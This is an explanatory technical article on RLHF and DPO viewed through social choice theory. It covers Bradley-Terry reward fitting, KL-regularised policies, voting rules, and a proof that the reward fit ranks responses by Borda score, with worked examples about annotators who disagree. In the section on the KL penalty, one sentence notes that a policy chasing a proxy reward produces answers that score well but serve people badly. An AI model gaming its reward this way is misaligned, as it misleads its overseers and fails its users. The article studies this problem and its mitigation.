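# Preference aggregation rules and training procedures in learning from human feedback, and their formal properties

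## From human comparisons to a trained model

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, so it can continue a question but doesn't reliably answer one. Developers therefore show people alternative answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train the model to give answers like the preferred ones more often. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

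People want different things from an answer, yet they all get the same model. A procedure that trains one model from their judgements therefore combines conflicting preferences, whether or not its designers thought of it as voting. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining individual preferences into a collective decision, provides terms for describing how. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey the work that applies it to language models. They trace much of the trouble to treating annotators as interchangeable, so that disagreement between them counts as noise around a common truth.

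### Collecting comparisons

Before training a model on preferences, developers fine-tune it on examples of questions and good answers so that it follows instructions. Then, for each prompt, they sample two responses and ask an annotator which is better. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 examples for the fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts with comparisons, and 31,000 prompts for the last stage of training (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Later recipes use much more data.

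Some interfaces ask annotators to rank several responses or pick the best one, and developers then convert the answer into pairwise comparisons. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues had 3,603 annotators in five countries pick one of four responses, and released 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of the 2,582 prompts. The two earlier datasets they compare it with had one annotator per prompt, so they don't show whether a second person would have chosen differently. The choice of candidates can also hide disagreement, because annotators can't express a preference for a kind of response they aren't shown. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the ordinary way, the set included one that leaned towards traditional or religious values only 15% of the time, averaged over models. Asking a model for four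 responses with diverse values raised that to 60%.

The central quantity in the theory is the win rate P(y over z), the share of the population that prefers response y to response z. Each recorded comparison of y and z is a random draw that favors y with this probability.

### Fitting the reward model

Developers next fit a reward model r, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. The link between that number and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength, and that y beats z with a probability equal to y's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e to the power of a reward gives

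$$P(y \text{ over } z) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(z)}} = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A reward gap of 0 gives a win rate of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The win rate depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it.

Fitting is by maximum likelihood. For each comparison in which someone chose y⁺ over y⁻, the loss is

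$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)\big),$$

and training lowers the sum of these terms over the dataset. A single pair of responses shows what the loss does with a divided population. If a share P of annotators prefers y, and d is the reward gap between y and z, the average loss is −P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log σ(−d). Its derivative is σ(d) − P, so the best gap is the one that reproduces the split exactly, d = log(P/(1 − P)). A 60% majority gives a gap of about 0.41. If everyone prefers y, no finite gap is best: the loss goes on falling as the gap widens, and only the limits of the network and of the training time hold it back.

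With three or more responses, the rewards cannot reproduce every possible set of pairwise win rates. The reward gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so if 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model implies that 69% prefer A to C. In a real population, the share may be different. When the win rates do not fit the model, minimising the loss produces a compromise, which in the idealised case orders responses by their average win rate, or Borda score.

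### From reward to policy

The last step changes the language model itself. Its policy π is the probability distribution over responses that it gives to a prompt, and the reference policy π_ref is the same distribution before preference training. For a fixed prompt, developers look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \tau \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

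and in practice they average this over many prompts. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref, and the KL weight τ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that pursues it without restraint tends to end up with responses that score well and serve people badly. (Notation varies confusingly here: Lambert writes β for τ, while Halpern and colleagues write β for 1/τ.)

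This problem has an exact solution. Take the candidate

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\tau},$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = τ log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. Put that expression into the objective and the reference policy cancels, leaving

$$\tau \log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

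The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

The trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/τ), where r is the response's reward. The effect of a given majority therefore depends heavily on τ. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and 60% of people prefer the first, so that their rewards differ by log 1.5. After training, the odds in favour of the first are 1.5 to the power 1/τ. With τ = 1, the policy gives the first response 60% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. With τ = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the policy gives the response preferred by the other 40% less than 2% of the time.

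### Direct preference optimisation

The same algebra gives a method that skips the reward model. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, credit it to Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 as direct preference optimisation (DPO). Any policy π can be read as the optimum for some reward, namely τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z. The constant Z is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and there the two copies of τ log Z cancel. Substituting the expression into the loss gives

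$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right).$$

Developers can minimise this loss directly on the recorded comparisons, without fitting r or sampling fresh responses during training. In theory, the solution is the same as for the two-stage procedure if the policy is flexible enough to represent the optimum and the data cover the relevant responses. DPO took some months to catch on. According to Lambert, it spread in late 2023, once people found that it needed a lower learning rate. He judges that reinforcement learning has continued to win out despite its added complexity.

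### Preference training in 2026

In early 2023, RLHF took up most of the interest in post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a product. Lambert, writing in November 2026, describes it as one component among several and places the main area of innovation in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether, for example, a mathematical answer is correct. Some models combine the two methods. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers, while DeepSeek R1 trained mostly on checkable answers but used preference reward models in its final stage. Several 2026 models, including Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3, were made by training a set of specialist models and distilling them into one. Constitutional AI also uses comparisons. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, a language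 model judges pairs of responses against a list of written principles, and its judgements are used to train a reward model much as human judgements would be. Human comparisons can also enter through written grading criteria. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts compare research reports, trained a model to write rubrics that reproduce the experts' choices, and used the rubric scores as rewards. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) grant that human feedback may become less central with time, but note that it remains central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation. People are also likely to disagree in these areas for reasons that no program can check.

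### The vocabulary of voting

In voting terms, the responses to a prompt are the alternatives and the people who judge them are the voters. A profile lists every voter's ranking of the alternatives. An aggregation rule takes the profile, or a summary of it, and returns a collective winner, ranking or set of scores.

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by majority in head-to-head comparison, but one may not exist. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters: four rank A over B over C, four A over C over B, nine B over C over A, four C over A over B, and two C over B over A. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. Three voting rules elect different winners here. The Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly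 eliminates the response with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest of the three majorities, elects B.

An axiom is a property that one might demand of a rule on every profile. The weakest is unanimity, which requires the rule to rank y above z if every voter does. Axioms let people compare rules without first agreeing on the right answer, but they can conflict. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, a rule that always returns a consistent ranking, respects unanimity, and ranks each pair using only the voters' preferences between those two must be a dictatorship, in which one voter's ranking always prevails.

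Elections differ from preference training in ways that affect how these ideas carry over. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates and usually a full ballot from each voter. Annotators see a tiny sample of an unlimited space of responses, and the reward model must then score responses that nobody has judged. The outcome also differs because a language model samples its responses, so the outcome for a prompt is a lottery, or probability distribution over responses. Conitzer and colleagues see this as an advantage because always giving the same answer to a controversial question leaves out some side of the debate.

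Comparisons also carry less information than a profile. If half the voters rank A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse, every win rate is 0.5. The win rates are the same if half rank B over C over A and the other half the reverse. Yet B is everyone's middle choice in the first population and half the voters' favourite in the second. No method that uses only win rates can distinguish these populations.

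### Disagreement and noise

Suppose 60% of the recorded answers favour y over z. Everyone could lean towards y but pick z 40% of the time, by mistake or on a whim, or 60% of people could firmly prefer y and 40% firmly prefer z. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the counts, so the reward gap is the same in both cases. Collecting more answers helps identify a shared preference, but if there are two groups, it only measures their sizes more precisely, and somebody still has to decide how much weight the smaller group's preference should get.

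Asking people the same question twice gives some idea of how noisy their answers are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements after three days and chose the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 74% when they had first rated one response much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated near-identical items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with many models, the two scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of cases. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the rate was 36%, though some of those pairs differed in meaning and deserved different scores. Among pairs with the same meaning, 29% of ratings were more than 15 points apart. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms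 annotators also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, a bias that hiring more annotators of the same kind will not remove.

Annotators often disagree with one another. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual votes behind two datasets whose published versions had merged them. They did not count a pair as diverging if no annotator felt strongly about it. Annotators still diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which had three to five.

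Noise alone could produce a good deal of the apparent conflict in these rates. A person who picks their own favourite 80% of the time will repeat a choice in 68% of cases, which is the retest figure above. Four such people with the same favourite would still fail to be unanimous on 59% of pairs, though this calculation relies on data from ten participants doing a different task. The rates also depend on how ties are counted. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), where five annotators judged 120 pairs, 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice, and annotators who both picked a side mostly picked the same one.

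The causes of disagreement are better evidence that people's preferences really differ. *Diverging Preferences* examined samples of response pairs on which annotators disagreed. Length was a factor in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and an ambiguous prompt was a factor in about a fifth. Factual or other errors in the responses were a factor in only 14% and 24%. Liking short answers is a matter of taste, and there is no reason to expect more careful annotation to remove it. The survey of 15,000 people by Zhang, Milli and colleagues also supports this. They averaged each person's choices over many prompts, which reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, and still found that people in every country varied widely in whether they preferred secular or traditional responses, and in whether they preferred responses that favoured self-expression or security.

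### Three responses and two groups

A small preference profile with no noise is enough to distinguish many training methods, and it will serve as the test case from here on. One prompt has three responses, A, B and C. Of the population, 55% rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. For example, A could be a short answer, B a long one, and C the same long answer with clumsy formatting. The majority prefers brevity, while the minority values detail so much that it prefers even C to A. Everyone prefers B to C.

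| Share who prefer the row to the column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – |

Here the win rates happen to determine the profile. Everyone ranks B over C, so only three rankings are possible, and since A's win rate is 0.55 against both B and C, nobody ranks A between them. A beats both by majority, so it is the Condorcet winner, but 45% of the population rank it last, while nobody ranks B last.

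## The path from a dataset to a policy, stage by stage

Preference training is a composed function that takes a dataset to win rates P, then to a reward r, and finally to a policy π:

$$\text{dataset} \;\longrightarrow\; P \;\longrightarrow\; r \;\longrightarrow\; \pi .$$

Each stage works only from the output of the stage before it, so later stages can't recover information that an earlier one drops. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this kind of loss in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A reward is partially identifiable if several different rewards fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. The ambiguity is harmless if all of them lead to the same end result, which here is the policy.

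### What each stage discards

Counting answers to get win rates discards the record of which answers came from the same person. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a result of Qin and colleagues that identifying the types of annotator in a mixed population requires rankings of three or more responses, because pairwise comparisons cannot do it. Counting also discards strength of preference. Someone who can't stand z and someone who finds y marginally better than z each contribute one answer. A large fitted reward gap therefore shows that most people agreed, but not that anyone had a strong preference. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey start from the win rates alone, so they lack both kinds of information.

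The Bradley-Terry fit then reduces the win rates to a reward for each response. A prompt with m responses has m(m − 1)/2 win rates but only m − 1 independent reward gaps. If the win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gaps preserve them exactly. If not, populations with different win rates can end up with the same rewards. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, and annotators compare all pairs equally often. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, as it would if people were evenly split on every pair.

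The last stage loses very little information. Adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt multiplies each term π_ref(y)exp(r(y)/τ) and the normalising constant Z by exp(c/τ), so the policy, like the win rates, does not change. The policy also depends only on the ratio r/τ, so doubling both r and τ leaves it unchanged. A response to which the reference policy gives zero probability keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

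The sizes of the reward gaps affect the policy, and training infers them entirely from disagreement and noise in the comparisons. In Skalse and colleagues' analysis, noisy comparisons reveal more about a reward than noiseless ones, because the frequency of "mistakes" shows how close two options are. Noiseless comparisons show only which option is better. For example, a person who assigns two responses rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same noiseless answers as someone who assigns them 10 and 0, yet at τ = 1 and with a uniform reference, the corresponding policies choose the better response 73% and over 99.99% of the time. The result requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form, which can't be taken for granted with human annotators.

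Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, also question the usual assumption that people comparing short clips of behaviour prefer the one with the higher total reward. They propose that people instead prefer the clip that departs less from the best possible decisions. Under their model, people would prefer a clip of a car scraping a wall while escaping a crash to one of an undamaged car about to hit the wall. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons, their model always identifies a reward with the right optimal policies, while the total-reward model can fail to, for instance when the preferences contain no noise. The two models coincide when people compare complete language model answers to the same prompt, because both answers start from the same place and both come to an end. They can differ when the answers are unfinished.

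There may also be no reward that fits the preferences. A policy is a lottery over responses, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, preferences between lotteries come from an expected reward only if they satisfy four conditions. They must be complete and transitive, mixing two lotteries with the same third one must not change which is better, and some mixture of the best and worst of three lotteries must be as good as the middle one. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) gives an example that violates the last two, in which any chance of an unacceptable outcome makes a lottery worse than every lottery with no such chance. No reward expresses this goal, but it still has optimal policies.

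### Combining people at different stages

Developers can combine people's preferences at any stage of the pipeline, and the result depends on which stage they choose. The example here has two responses, y and z, a uniform reference policy, and two groups of equal size. The reward for y minus the reward for z is +4 in the keen group and −1 in the doubtful group. If members answer with Bradley-Terry noise, the keen group picks y 98% of the time and the doubtful group 27%, for an overall rate of 63%. The table gives the final policy's probability of y.

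| How the groups are combined | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the answers by the majority's choice, then fit a reward | 1.00 (limit) | 1.00 (limit) |
| Fit one reward to everybody's answers | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Fit a reward for each group and average the rewards | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Train a policy for each group and mix the policies | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent deployments have reduced the answers to majority labels. According to them, this changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the running example with responses A, B and C, the Copeland rule ranks A, the Condorcet winner, first. A fit to the raw win rates would rank B first, because B's average win rate is 72.5% and A's is 55%.

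Fitting one reward to everybody's answers combines their preferences in the loss, which weights each answer equally. People who give more answers therefore have more influence on the reward. If the keen group supplied two thirds of the answers, the policy at τ = 1 would choose y 74% of the time instead of 63%.

Averaging rewards has a neat consequence for the policy. Let person or group i have reward r_i and weight w_i, with weights that sum to one. Training on r_i alone would give a policy π_i proportional to π_ref exp(r_i/τ). Training on the average reward gives

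$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\tau}
=\prod_i\Big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_i(y)/\tau}\Big)^{w_i}
\;\propto\;\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}.$$

The middle step holds because the weights sum to one, so the powers of π_ref multiply to π_ref. The result is the normalised geometric mean of the individual policies. In the example, the average gap is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 0.82. Mixing the policies instead takes their arithmetic mean, (0.98 + 0.27)/2 = 0.63.

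A geometric mean is small whenever one of its factors is close to zero, so a group that strongly rejects a response can nearly veto it. A mixture keeps every group's favourite in proportion to the group's weight. In the running example, suppose each group's reward falls by 2 with each step down its ranking, so the majority gives A, B and C the rewards 4, 2 and 0 and the minority gives them 0, 4 and 2. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference, averaging the rewards with weights 0.55 and 0.45 yields a policy that picks B, the compromise answer, 61% of the time and A 30%, while mixing the two groups' policies with the same weights yields one that picks A 48% of the time and B 45%.

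The two means also minimise KL divergences in opposite directions. As the previous section showed, training on r_i amounts to minimising KL(π‖π_i), so training on the average reward minimises the weighted average of KL(π‖π_i). The mixture minimises the weighted average of KL(π_i‖π). The first objective heavily penalises a policy for giving probability to something that a group avoids, and the second for leaving out something that a group likes.

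The average reward also depends on the scale of each person's reward. The constant in r_i doesn't affect how the average ranks responses, but doubling r_i doubles that person's influence. If someone with utility u_i answers with precision β_i, the reward fitted to their answers is β_i u_i. So consistent annotators influence the average more than erratic ones do, even if they care no more about the outcome.

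### Aggregating and merging policies

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, avoid the problem of scale by applying voting rules to policies. In their setting, people share one environment but have different reward functions, and rescaling a person's rewards doesn't change that person's ranking of policies. Ordinary voting rules use only rankings, but there are infinitely many policies to rank, so Alamdari and colleagues measure volume. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes the set of policies a many-sided solid. A person's score for a policy is the share of the solid's volume made up of policies the person likes no better than that one. For a single prompt, the solid is the set of all lotteries over responses.

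With these scores, the Borda count selects the policy with the highest total score. A more egalitarian rule maximises the lowest score. There is always a policy that every person finds at least as good as a fraction 1/e (about 37%) of all policies, and the centre of mass of the solid is one such policy. With one prompt and three responses, the guarantee rises to (2/3)², or about 44%. No better general guarantee is possible, because in the worst case each person wants only one response and no two people want the same one.

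In the experiment, a system could inspect one of five warehouses at a time, and people differed in which warehouses they cared about and how large a penalty they gave an incident. When five people each cared about a different warehouse, maximising the sum of rewards almost ignored one person. The Gini index of inequality (0 is perfect equality) was 0.44 when the system maximised the summed rewards, 0.29 when it maximised the lowest raw reward, and 0.02 under both the Borda and the egalitarian volume rules. The difference is large, but the environment had only 243 states and the researchers estimated the volumes from half a million random policies, whereas a language model has a vastly bigger space of possible answers.

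Trained language models are easier to combine if one gives up the ranking. To sample from a mixture, a developer can pick one of the models at random for each prompt and let it write the whole answer. Merging instead averages the parameters of models that started from the same reference, leaving a single model. If each policy has the form π_ref(y) exp(θ_i·ψ(y)) up to normalisation, where ψ(y) is a fixed list of features, then averaging the parameters θ_i again gives the geometric mean. Real language models don't have this form, but *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that close to the reference policy, τ log(π/π_ref) is approximately linear in the change of parameters. Merging models that have moved only a little from the reference is therefore roughly the same as averaging their rewards, with the same near-vetoes and the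 same sensitivity to scale. This may not hold for models that have moved a long way.

### When DPO and two-stage training agree

DPO fits the policy directly, so it combines people's preferences in the loss, as training a single reward model does. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO ends with the same policy as training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it, under fairly strong conditions: both methods solve their optimisation problems exactly, the reward models can represent the same functions as the rewards implied by the policies, and the policy class contains the optimum. Both methods then maximise the same likelihood, written in different variables. The result holds for any amount of data.

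Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when those conditions fail. They assume that a true reward generates the comparisons and that data is unlimited, and they measure each policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

| | The optimal policy is in the policy class | The optimal policy is outside it |
|---|---|---|
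| The true reward is in the reward class | Equal | Two-stage training is at least as good, sometimes strictly better |
| The true reward is outside it | DPO is at least as good, sometimes strictly better | Either can win; equal if the two classes match |

An example from Gopalan and colleagues shows that DPO can make a restricted policy worse than the reference policy. Three responses U, V and W have true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy is uniform. The policy has one adjustable number θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so it can make V more likely only by making U less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between U and W, DPO sets θ to reproduce the reward gap of 1 between them, which requires θ = 1/τ. With τ = 5, the probability of V, the best response, falls from 33% to 27%, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.94. Two-stage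 training with an accurate reward model would move θ in the opposite direction, raising the probability of V to 37% and the expected reward to 1.04.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO selects, from the rewards its policies can express, the one whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often annotators compared it. When no policy fits every pair, those weights determine which errors DPO makes, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the loss to account for the mismatch, so that the policy doesn't have to.

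There is some reason to expect the policy to be the weaker of the two models. A reward model scores a finished answer, while a policy has to choose the next word, and the right choice depends on how good the possible continuations are under the reference policy. Shi and colleagues derive this from the optimal policy's formula and conclude that a policy has the harder function to learn. This would explain why a small reward model can be good enough. InstructGPT, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

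The methods also perform differently when data is limited. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) bounds how far each method falls short of its objective after n comparisons, assuming that rewards are linear in d_R features and that policies' log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. The shortfall is of order √(d_R/n) for two-stage training and d_P/(τn) for DPO. If developers tune τ to the sample size, which method does better depends on whether the reward or the policy needs more features. When the true reward isn't linear, two-stage training has a constant error that more data can't remove, whereas lowering τ can reduce DPO's extra error.

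Shi and colleagues find a gap even when the two models have the same number of features, d. In their task, the answer is two words long and the reward for the first word depends on only k of the features. A reward model that exploits this sparsity can reduce its squared error to order k log(d)/n, while with enough data no estimator of the DPO model can do better than order d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the second figure is about 14 times the first, ignoring constants. The gap arises because the policy's target combines the reward with the reference model's probabilities, and the combination isn't sparse. Their experiments with a small GPT-2 model agree, with reward modelling coming to outperform DPO as the training set shrank from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000. But the theorem covers a task built to show the gap, and ordinary reward-model training doesn't search for sparse solutions.

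### Missing responses and fresh comparisons

The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of compared responses, so it does not determine how much probability goes to responses that nobody compared. Suppose there are three responses, a uniform reference and τ = 1, and annotators compare only y and z, choosing y 60% of the time. Any policy that makes y 1.5 times as likely as z minimises the loss, whether it gives the third response 40% of the probability or 95%. In two-stage training, the reward model's estimate for the third response may also be poor, but the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy produces. If all rewards lie within a range R, no response can become more than exp(R/τ) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Raheja and Pochhi cite a related theorem by Song and colleagues, under which DPO needs data that cover everything any policy might produce,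 while online reinforcement learning needs to cover only what the optimal policy produces.

Developers can fill the gaps by sampling new responses from the model during training, called online training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, a fixed reward model scored several responses, and the best and worst became a training pair. The offline run drew all responses from the starting model, while the online run drew them from the most recently updated model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction following that uses a language model as judge, the length-adjusted win rate was 27.3% before training, 53.2% after offline DPO and 83.1% after online DPO. Refreshing the sampling model only every ten updates gave 81.6%, and GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method,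 gave 75.2%. The choice of loss mattered much less than which model the responses came from. No humans labelled the pairs, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well online training would serve people who disagree.

In summarisation experiments by Swamy and colleagues, online DPO beat offline DPO with the same starting model and the same human data, and it improved a model that had already been through offline DPO. This is surprising because the online labels came from a reward model, which, as they point out, can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. They doubt that missing coverage is the whole explanation, because the gap remained when both methods used the same regularisation. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a good judge can be learned from less data than a good writer,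 and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple judge. Consistent with this, a much smaller reward model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the size of the policy. They present this explanation as the hypothesis that their tests didn't rule out, and it wouldn't apply to tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

If people label the fresh responses, online training changes the aggregation as well. The idealised Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses sampled for comparison. In the running example, let c be the share of C among those samples, and count comparisons between identical responses as ties. B's average win rate then exceeds A's by 0.45c − 0.05(1 − c), which is positive only if c is above 10%. When the three responses are equally common, B comes first because it does better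 than A against C. But everyone prefers B to C, so training makes C rarer. If τ is low enough for C's share to drop below 10%, a reward model fitted to new comparisons will put A first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

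## Which voting rule the Bradley-Terry fit computes

With unlimited data and a separate reward for every response, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses to a prompt by Borda score. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this happens even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

### The Borda theorem

Suppose developers draw both responses in each comparison independently from the same distribution d, and count a response compared with itself as a tie. The average loss is then

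$$L(r) = -\sum_{y}\sum_{z} d(y)\,d(z)\,P(y \text{ over } z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

For a single pair, the derivative of the loss was the predicted win rate minus the actual one. With more responses, these differences add up:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = d(y)\sum_z d(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y \text{ over } z)\Big].$$

At the minimum every derivative is zero, so each response y that appears in the comparisons satisfies

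$$\sum_z d(z)\,P(y \text{ over } z) \;=\; \sum_z d(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

The left side is y's Borda score, and the right side is the model's predicted average win rate for y. The fit therefore matches every response's average win rate, even if it mispredicts individual pairs. Every response faces the same mix of opponents, so the right side is the same strictly increasing function of r(y) for all of them. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and vice versa. Halpern and colleagues give this proof.

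This result depends on the equal mix of opponents. If annotators in the running example compared A with B and A with C but never B with C, the fit could match both win rates exactly. A would come first, ahead of each of the others by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Adding comparisons of B with C puts B first, even though the annotators' preferences are unchanged.

### The fitted rewards in the running example

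When all three pairs are compared equally often and A's reward is set to 0, the fitted rewards are 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. These rewards imply the following win rates.

| Pair | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| A over C | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The fit misses every pair's win rate by 0.18, but the errors cancel for each response, so A's win rates add up to 1.10 in both columns and B's to 1.45. To match these totals, the fit has to reverse the majority between A and B.

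With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the trained policy chooses A 33% of the time, B 55% and C 12%. With τ = 0.1, it chooses B more than 99% of the time. B leads in both cases even though 55% of people prefer A. If a share m of the population held the majority's ranking, A's win rates would add up to 2m and B's to 2 − m, so A would come first only if m exceeded two thirds.

The theorem fixes only the order of the rewards. The ratio between two responses' probabilities after DPO depends on τ, but their Borda scores don't. DPO therefore doesn't raise each response's probability in proportion to its Borda score, although Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes it that way. The order also applies to how much training raises or lowers a response's probability relative to the reference policy, not to its final probability. With the same rewards and τ = 1, if the reference policy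 chose A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the trained policy would still choose A 79% of the time and B 17%.

### From chess to language models

Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 and fitted it by maximum likelihood to the results of the 1924 New York chess tournament, as *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026) recounts. Bradley and Terry later developed it independently, according to *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025). If every pair of players meets equally often, the fitted strengths rank the players in the same order as their tournament scores, which *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls a familiar result.

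Halpern and colleagues find the equation between actual and predicted averages in Zermelo's paper. Zermelo and several later writers assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley-Terry model, in which case every sensible method gives the same order. The theorem is interesting when that assumption fails. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version closest to the one above. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the theorem for RLHF.

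### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context as anything that affects an annotator's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, random errors of judgement, and the instructions the annotator was following, if developers pool data collected under different instructions. The reward model has to give each response one number, so the fit averages over the hidden context, and the theorem shows that it does so by Borda score.

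Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

Suppose a chatbot mentions a grant for low-income students, who make up 20% of its users. They each gain 20 units of utility, and the other 80% of users each lose 1. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2 but wins 20% of comparisons. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, average utility would fall by 0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. No algorithm that receives only the comparisons can correctly determine in both cases whether mentioning the grant raises average utility. Siththaranjan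 and colleagues prove this limit in general and warn designers not to treat learned rewards as expected utilities.

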